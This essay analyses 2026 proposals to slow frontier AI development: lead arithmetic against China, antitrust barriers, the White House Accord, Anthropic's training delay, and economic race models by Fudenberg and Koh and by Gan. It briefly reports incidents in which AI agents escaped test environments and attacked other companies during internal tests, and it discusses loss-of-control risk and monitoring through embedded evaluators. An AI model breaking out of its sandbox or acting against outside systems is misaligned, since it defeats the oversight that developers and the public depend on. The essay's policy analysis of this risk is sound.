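None of the quick endorsements included a figure, such as how many months to wait or how much computing power to leave idle. The companies also had political reasons to sound cautious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

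### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei's proposal allowed for only a limited slowdown. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that any slowdown among democracies would be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian states, because if the companies slowed down by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and threaten national security.

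The plan needs more than one company because a developer that slows down alone can give up only as much time as its lead over its nearest rival, usually another American company. If all the American companies slow down together, they can use their lead over China. If China joins too, the size of that lead no longer limits how long they can slow down.

Suppose the leader is 12 months of full-speed work away from a dangerous level of capability, and its rival is 6 months behind. The rival will get there in 18 months, so the leader can take at most 6 extra months and still arrive first. This limit is the same whether the leader stops for 6 months or works at two-thirds speed throughout.

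In practice, a leader would want to keep some of its lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a two-year lead might allow six months of safety work, which would use a quarter of the lead. The table applies that fraction to shorter leads, assuming the dangerous level is still 12 months away.

| Lead over the rival | Extra time from a quarter of the lead | Extra time from the whole lead | Slowest average pace that doesn't lose the lead |
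|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 3 months | 80% of full speed |
| 8 months | 2 months | 8 months | 60% |
| 24 months | 6 months | 24 months | 33% |

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones. On the terms Amodei suggested in 2025, that lead would give developers between three weeks and two months of extra time. Even the whole lead would fall short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. His argument therefore depends on the parts of the plan he considered hardest, unless the United States can lengthen its lead or China would slow down for some other reason.

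**An overestimated lead** makes the problem worse. If the leader thinks it is 8 months ahead and slows down by 6, but its true lead is 3, its rival ends up 3 months ahead. This could happen because the estimates leave out unreleased models. If the true lead were equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 8 months, a 4-month slowdown would lose the lead one time in five, and a 6-month slowdown three times in five.

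**The rival may also slow down.** As tilmanr and Schaeffer argued, part of China's progress comes from copying American models and obtaining American chips. Suppose half of the rival's speed depends on the leader's and falls in proportion to it. If the leader then works at half speed, the rival slows to three-quarters. In the example above, both would take 24 months to reach the dangerous level, so a 6-month lead would allow 12 extra months instead of 6. In general, a lead of L months allows up to L/(1 − k) extra months, where k is the share of the rival's speed that depends on the leader. If k is a third, a 6-month lead allows up to 9 extra months.

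*America First* makes a similar argument about open models, though it calls the idea speculation. It adds that American companies could publish new capabilities more slowly while slowing their internal work much less. Rivals would then have less to copy, which would protect the lead. But slower publication would do little about the danger that alarmed Amodei, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests.

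A slowdown could instead encourage the rival. If a Chinese developer saw a chance to win and worked 20 percent faster, it would reach the dangerous level in 15 months instead of 18, and the leader's 6 extra months would shrink to 3. Using up the lead early also leaves the two sides closer together when their systems are most dangerous. In the 2013 race model, the smaller the lead, the fewer precautions the leader can take without losing it.

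### Whether computing power changes the calculation

Parrack thinks the United States should protect its advantage in computing power rather than a lead measured in months. It has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and closing that gap would take years. Anthropic's paper on 2028 also calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. Parrack would limit how much computing power companies use for research but let them keep using AI for everything else.

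Parrack argues that a leading American company, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, could match its rival's speed with part of that power and use the rest for safety and security. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American company's research would go about 1.9 times as fast as its rival's if the two had equally good models.

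The remaining advantage would also matter in the economy and in war. If China used half of its one unit of computing power for research and the United States used half a unit of its nine, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI systems, 17 times as much as China. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1.

If Parrack is right, losing the lead for a while would be a setback the United States could reverse, and Amodei's ceiling would be a warning rather than a hard limit. A company that had fallen three months behind and then worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would catch up in a little over three months.

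If the United States were progressing at 1.9 times China's speed, its lead should have grown by most of a year every year. The lead has instead averaged about seven months since 2023, with no steady growth, which gives some reason for doubt. Parrack's estimate could be too high, or Chinese companies may have kept up because following is easier than leading, an advantage they would lose if they moved in front. Parrack considers other ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, and the collapse of export controls.

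Theft is a more immediate problem, and Parrack argues that time spent on security uses up the lead but also protects it. Rushing can also cause delays. By October, forced pauses in training and a canceled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks.

Astral Codex Ten estimated that safety demands would set the United States back only 1 or 2 percent in its race with China. That estimate covers rules such as testing and reporting. A deliberate slowdown, such as working at 80 percent of full speed, would set the country back far more.

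### Who should decide the pace

On September 12, the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. It is reasonable to suspect that here, because a limit on how fast everyone can improve tends to preserve the current ranking, and Anthropic was near the front. Anthropic could also afford expensive audits more easily than a new company could. But the leader isn't the only one who gains from a common limit. Musk supported the idea even though his company was behind.

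Sacks's challenge also left out the reason for the proposal. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back alone gets the worst result, so refusing to do so doesn't show that it would break a common rule. He did have a point, though, because a company can take small, useful steps without risking its position, and one that wouldn't take even those would deserve suspicion.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting Amodei or the industry decide what to do about it. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei's concern was genuine, Karpf wanted people to take it just seriously enough "to stop entrusting him with so much power".

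This is an argument for public rules, which much of Amodei's plan also requires. The disagreement is over how much the companies should decide before Congress acts. If they choose the evaluators, write the standards and define what counts as dangerous progress, legislators may later find it easiest to adopt the companies' version. But if the companies do nothing in the meantime, Congress may have no tested method to adopt.

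### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it harder for companies to adopt the most obvious solution, an agreement to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Each company may decide on its own to release fewer models, but if several promise one another to do so, a court could treat the promise as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. Customers would have fewer new products, and the companies might be able to charge more for the old ones.

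An agreement to slow down AI may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition was unsafe. An agreement to slow down AI would rest on a similar argument.

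Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Companies can usually share safety research or help write technical standards, as long as they don't use the meetings to coordinate prices or releases. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The surest route to a shared speed limit is a law that either exempts the agreement or sets the limit itself. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

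Companies that don't want to slow down can also use this law as an excuse. The law doesn't prevent a company from embedding evaluators, delaying a model or announcing in advance what would make the company stop.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump wanted the government to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the short text. It begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then asks each company for four layers of control:

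1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
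3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company works with an independent organization that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

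The clause on hacking was a direct response to the summer, when three of the six companies disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The role for outside auditors was also larger than in the White House commitments of 2023, which relied more on the companies' own testing.

But the accord does not limit the speed of development, even though the companies' calls for a slower pace led to the meeting. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". No Chinese company signed, nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

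The wording also leaves the companies a lot of freedom. An outside auditor that visits once a year could satisfy the third clause, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators would be there all the time. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies could decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The board committee may also be weak if one person controls the company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta through his voting shares. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

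The people who signed and promoted it disagreed about its purpose. Amodei saw it as a step toward a slower pace, but Sacks treated it more like a reason not to regulate. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. It would also regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

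Once a company has trained a better model, it can use that model to help design the next one, which can then help design a still better one. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a compulsory wait before that work begins, so that people can examine the new model before it influences its successor. He suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait on its own.

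If a company needed 90 days to produce each new model and could make no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16 percent, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by 67 to 100 percent. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Unless outsiders check, the company decides which models "advance the frontier" and so are subject to the wait.

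Amodei also opposed using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter safety rules in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed every regulation. These positions weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since a company looking for protection would probably want one mild federal law and a shield against lawsuits. But the other rules could still favor large companies.

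He argued that the United States could restrain China in other ways and had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and noted that Amodei had asked Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

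Six weeks is a real sacrifice if it delays the finished model by that long. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, or about a sixth of an eight-month one. This partly answers Sacks's call for voluntary action.

Anthropic had begun selling shares to the public on November 19, and its share price rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and buyers may have been reacting to something else, but the rise doesn't suggest that investors severely punish a company for a short delay.

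Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much the company gave up by delaying. A company might postpone training because its chips or data weren't ready and then describe the delay as a precaution. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the original schedule and the reasons for changing it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so this case could be an early test of how useful they are. Their findings wouldn't be worth much to competitors unless they were shared outside the company, including unwelcome ones.

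### OpenAI's support for pacing

OpenAI had been talking about a slower pace since July, when Altman said that slowing down might be necessary to give society "enough time" to prepare for new capabilities. In September he postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while still private. OpenAI also canceled the release of a model that month over safety concerns.

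OpenAI's other plans favored speed. On the day of the White House Accord, it announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Building an automated AI researcher also remained one of its main goals, although the employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit were about this kind of progress. A company can, without contradiction, want to build something and want everyone to build it more slowly. But most of the delays OpenAI accepted came after something had gone wrong, whereas pacing is supposed to provide time before that happens.

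### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers included safety researchers, people who want faster progress, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

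The organizers' main complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited its February decision to drop its promise to pause. Both facts are largely public. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. The disagreement is over whether Anthropic's good influence on other companies makes up for that.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is running two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices, and it draws its competitors into both. That might be a fair exchange if the best safety practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate".

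The statement is little help in judging whether Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI, Google or Moonshot, which is the comparison a customer or employee choosing between companies needs. Its criticism is more relevant to a government deciding whether to allow any of them to continue, which needs to know whether the safest is safe enough. The argument about less careful rivals tends to replace that question with the comparison between companies.

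Anthropic announced its training delay 12 days later. The criticism may have had some influence, but the delay had probably already begun, because it postponed work planned for November.

### Whether the pace fell

Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, less than two months after Amodei's first essay. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI reported that the model had scored a record 174 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. The result was also above the trend.

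By November 17 Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. On this measure Anthropic had led alone for about a week, which shows how little time a lead gives a company that slows down alone.

The models released in November don't show that the calls for a slower pace were insincere. Companies do much of the work on a model months before they release it, so those models largely reflect decisions made before September. A company that slowed its research on the day of the essay could still have released a record-breaking model eight weeks later. For the same reason, Anthropic's postponed training run can't affect the index until the resulting model comes out, sometime in 2027.

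The releases are still relevant because each company chose not to hold back its finished model. Holding it back would have given people more time to prepare for misuse, though it wouldn't necessarily have slowed the company's internal research. On the index, however, a company could appear to slow down by keeping its best model private while using it to build the next one.

Several months of data would be more informative than one release, especially alongside reports from embedded evaluators on how much computing power each company was devoting to new capabilities. By early December, Anthropic had announced one delay of at least six weeks and one waiting period of 14 days. The leading companies had not adopted a common limit on their pace.

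## Autumn 2026: whether competitors can keep to a common pace

Twelve days after Amodei's September essay, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models whether companies that care only about profit could keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them to. The model has two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, whereas each team in the 2013 race model chooses its level of safety only once.

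Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Danger begins only when the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and a pause removes the danger only once safety knowledge has caught up. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

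### When both firms pace and when both race

Suppose a month of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by 2 percent and lowers its rival's by 1 percent. Both firms discount future profits by 3 percent a month, and safety advances at half of full speed. (These figures are only illustrative, but they keep the proportions of one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.)

Both firms' profits grow by 1 percent a month if they race, and by 0.5 percent if they both work at half speed and keep pace with safety work. Racing therefore adds half a percentage point of growth, which is worth the danger only if the monthly risk of disaster is below 0.5 percent.

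If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to half speed reduces the firm's growth by 1 percentage point, because it loses half of its own 2 percent and its rival does as much damage as before. It will slow down only if the monthly risk is above 1 percent.

| Monthly risk while AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes for two level firms |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Both race |
| 0.5% to 1% | Both race, or both pace |
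| Above 1% | Both pace |

The middle row is an assurance game. At a monthly risk of 0.9 percent, pacing is worth 40 months of current profits to each firm and racing is worth 34.5, but a firm that expects a race still does better by joining it.

In the top row, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason to want an agreement. The public might still want one, because the only harm the model includes is the loss of profits that a disaster would destroy. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep to a common pace if they also cared about the wider harm.

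Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advances at 90 percent of full speed, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 percent to 0.1 and 0.2 percent, because staying level with safety then slows growth very little. A leader that publishes useful safety methods could therefore help its rivals hold back too. But research that only makes disasters less likely, without letting safety catch up sooner, pushes the firms toward racing, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

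The firms may also start too late. If they are level with each other but already ahead of safety, they have to accept some danger while they wait for it to catch up. At a monthly risk of 0.9 percent, they pause if that will take no more than about 12 months. If it would take longer, they do better by racing, so they keep going.

A firm that is behind races until it catches up. In the model, this adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the more capable AI. The leader can let its rival catch up while it waits for safety, race a little further first, or race forever. A leader that keeps holding back therefore loses its lead. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on American companies keeping some of their lead over China while they slow down.

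### Hidden models and distrust

Fudenberg and Koh also account for unreleased models by letting each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly works at full speed while its rival works at half speed gains half a month of lead for every month it stays hidden. The rival can race once it finds out, but it can't recover the lost ground because both firms have the same top speed.

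Whether firms can keep to a common pace depends on the delay and the monthly risk. With the figures above, they can do so with a delay of up to about 9 months if the risk is 0.6 percent, and up to about 20 months if it is 0.7 percent. Above 1 percent, they can do so with any delay, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on AI systems before release. Their model probably understates how much this matters, because it assumes that a hidden system is harmless until the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during internal tests.

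*Racing to Ruin*, published in July by the same economists, examines what happens when each firm suspects its rival will never stop. With low trust, both firms race until disaster, even if the suspicion is wrong. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring doesn't always help in that model. At moderate levels of trust, a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait rather than stop first. Monitoring then has to become even faster before it makes restraint stable.

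### How Gan's model works

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms can keep to a slower pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Gan asks how much faster three competing companies go than they would under a common rule, and which incentives cause the difference.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers, and the takeoff takes 18 months.

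Research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it gets, so four times as much computing power makes it twice as fast. More capable models also speed up research. If a company puts x percent of its computing power into capability research throughout, the number of months it needs, T, follows from this formula:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the company cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent, √(50/25) is 1.414, the bracket is 1.828, and the right-hand side is 3.586. Since 2 to the power 1.842 is 3.586, T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays the finish by only about four months, because the square root turns a factor of 2 into 1.414 and because a slower company does its later work with more computing power.

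**Hazard** is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use and adds up month by month. The rest comes from training a more capable model and depends on how far capability advances. If the hazard over the whole takeoff adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

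Safety research reduces both kinds of hazard. A year of it at the usual 5 percent share cuts the hazard of every later model by about 64 percent. Going slower allows more research before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the models in use. With Gan's figures, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the added exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add danger, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

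The 75 percent is an input to the scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also ran the model at 25 percent. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, though they weren't asked specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

### What makes the companies race

Two forces make each company go faster than the three would choose together.

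Each company has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the three together. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies, but a company that speeds up considers only its own loss, a third of the total. The second is that they are competing for a prize, the profits of commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5. A company with a year's lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this contest, because one of the three gets the prize however fast they go.

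Gan's common rule sets one research share for everyone, at the level that maximizes the companies' joint profits. Gan removed the forces one at a time to see what each contributes. The delay column shows how much another month of delay must reduce total hazard, H, for the companies to accept it.

| | Reduction in H that justifies a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
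|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 0.0275 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by only 27 points, or 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the damage is also willing to take three times as much risk for a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

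The results change considerably if the full-speed risk is 25 percent:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | 48 months |
| Share explained by the contest if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share explained by the contest if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

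At 25 percent, the gap falls to 21 points, and the hazard externality explains more than half of it on average. This matters for policy because liability for harm acts on the externality, while measures that shrink the prize act on the contest.

The contest's large share is partly a result of the method. Gan assumed that racing companies devote 50 percent of their computing power to research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that figure. Anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as investors who want quick returns or scientists who enjoy the work, would appear in the model as competition for the prize. The method fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because the other incentives alone would then push research above 50 percent.

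### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Suppose one of the three companies slows down to the pace of the common rule and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if only it slows down | Risk if all three use that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
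| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that almost stops its capability research on its own achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would. Its rivals no longer need to hurry as much to win, so they cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, but this delays them by only about two months. In other versions of the model, with a smaller prize, rivals would speed up if the company showed a little restraint.

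A voluntary promise by all three to use the 0.06 percent share wouldn't last either, since each would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise under some conditions, because each can see the other cheat and respond by racing. By contrast, the companies in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't punish cheating later. Gan's result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt promises that nobody can check than promises that evaluators monitor.

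A common rule is also much less effective if a foreign rival limits the delay. If the three companies may take at most 12 extra months, the best rule sets research at 7.7 percent and leaves a 47 percent risk. It achieves about 40 percent of the risk reduction that the unlimited rule does. The measured lead over China in 2026 was shorter than 12 months, so a slowdown within that lead would have to be even shorter.

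### More companies, or a shared frontier

In Gan's model, two racing companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent risk. Three companies put in 50 percent and face a 75 percent risk. Four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. The share rises with the number of companies because each has more rivals to take the prize from and ignores a larger part of the shared loss.

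Each new company in that calculation brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and found that the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Splitting up the industry can therefore make the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources don't grow.

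They also found that above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why an executive would sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

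The same threshold determines whether it is safe to give firms more resources. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk when there are few firms, because each has more to spend on safety, but they raise it when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a possible case for letting firms merge and then supporting those that remain, or for a cautious public AI project that would encourage private firms to be more careful. Mergers would also concentrate power.

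Competition can also slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay entering the market to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. This describes cautious buyers and latecomers better than it describes the companies already at the frontier.

Gan argues that the race would end if every company published each capability discovery immediately, because they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also immediately make every company's AI more capable and more dangerous, which would remove the hazard externality. The companies would then slow down to the pace of the common rule.

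Real open-source AI is very different from this. Companies release models after a delay, keep much of their research private, and can't withhold published discoveries from foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the paper's model is a loss of control, so the result excludes harm that criminals could do with open-source AI.

### Why the Accord leaves the race as fast as before

Gan argues that the White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so it leaves each company with the same reward for getting ahead. In the model, the racing companies still put 50 percent of their computing power into research.

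The Accord's audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more for safety. Suppose the audits raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing companies would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4 percent.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If it became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because the companies speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. In Gan's examples, speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Under these assumptions, a leader's safety discovery is still clearly worth having, even when all its rivals use it to go faster.

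Companies would probably speed up less than the model predicts. A company that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into research has none left for customers. Gan leaves income from customers out of the companies' goals, so nothing in the model stops them from doing this, but a real company needs the money.

Safety work doesn't have to slow capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service at the takeoff's average level, while capability advances on its original schedule. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous scenario. A company that fears losing its lead could therefore still pay for a lot of safety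 research by giving up revenue.

How much any of this achieves depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which a government wants to limit both danger and delay. The final model's hazard starts at 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. This takes about 17 months even if the company does nothing else. The government allows 30 months in total, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it will take more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both limits.

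### Restraint between countries

Gan applied the same approach to two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The follower starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its early progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, it has 12 months before the follower catches up, twice its original lead, because the follower has less and less left to copy.

Suppose the leader alone uses those 12 months for safety research. How much this helps depends on what happens to the follower's AI:

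| What happens to the follower | Risk if both race | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The danger ends when one country finishes | 80% | 29% |
| It finishes too, and learns about safety half as fast as the leader | 99% | 94% |
| It finishes too, and learns as fast as the leader does at full speed | 94% | 62% |
| It finishes too, and adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

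The leader's pause removes 51 percentage points of risk if finishing first ends the danger, for example because the winner's AI can defend everyone. If a less careful follower later finishes its own system, the same pause removes only 5 points. It removes 32 points if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and 47 if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A less careful follower therefore makes the leader's pause much less valuable, unless the follower adopts the leader's safety methods.

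Some domestic rules can make the world less safe while the follower races. A limit on monthly hazard lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, which gives the follower time to reach the most dangerous stage too. A rule that fixes research at 5 percent and safety at 25 percent throughout spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the global risk to 41 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger.

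If both countries pause, each can worry that the other will secretly continue. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a cheater caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation to deter cheating, although at that detection rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

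The agreement gets harder to sustain over time. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheated could catch up faster, and inspectors would have less time to catch it cheating. Inspections would have to be more frequent, which costs more, and eventually each country would do better in a race, where its payoff is 1.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Each country's payoff after paying for inspections |
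|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never reach an agreement. If the countries also agree to do the same safety research and verify that they do, the agreement lasts 25.5 months at the original inspection cost, because compliance is then safer and more valuable.

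A pause is harder for close rivals to agree on. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and at the original cost of inspections no agreement is possible even at the start. The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. But whatever the exact figures, if computing power keeps growing, a pause needs faster inspections every year unless the countries also limit that growth.

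### What the results depend on

In all these models, companies have some reason to go faster than they would if they chose a pace together, at least when the danger is high enough. In those that examine monitoring, hidden progress makes restraint harder. The models differ on whether one developer can start a slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back may bring about lasting restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down after a convincing commitment, while in Gan's main example rivals slow down only a little.

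The companies in Gan's race are identical, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's differ only in their starting positions. They race even though none is less careful or has worse values than the others. A real company may be right that its rivals are reckless, but these models show that it would face much of the same pressure if they were just like it.

How much slowing down helps depends mostly on two assumptions that nobody can yet test well. One is that extra time produces safety research that works, and the other is about whether the danger ends once somebody finishes first. Gan estimates a 6 percent risk under a common rule, assuming that the danger ends when the takeoff does. In the two-country model, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk if the first to finish ends the danger, and a 79 percent risk if the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes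 too.

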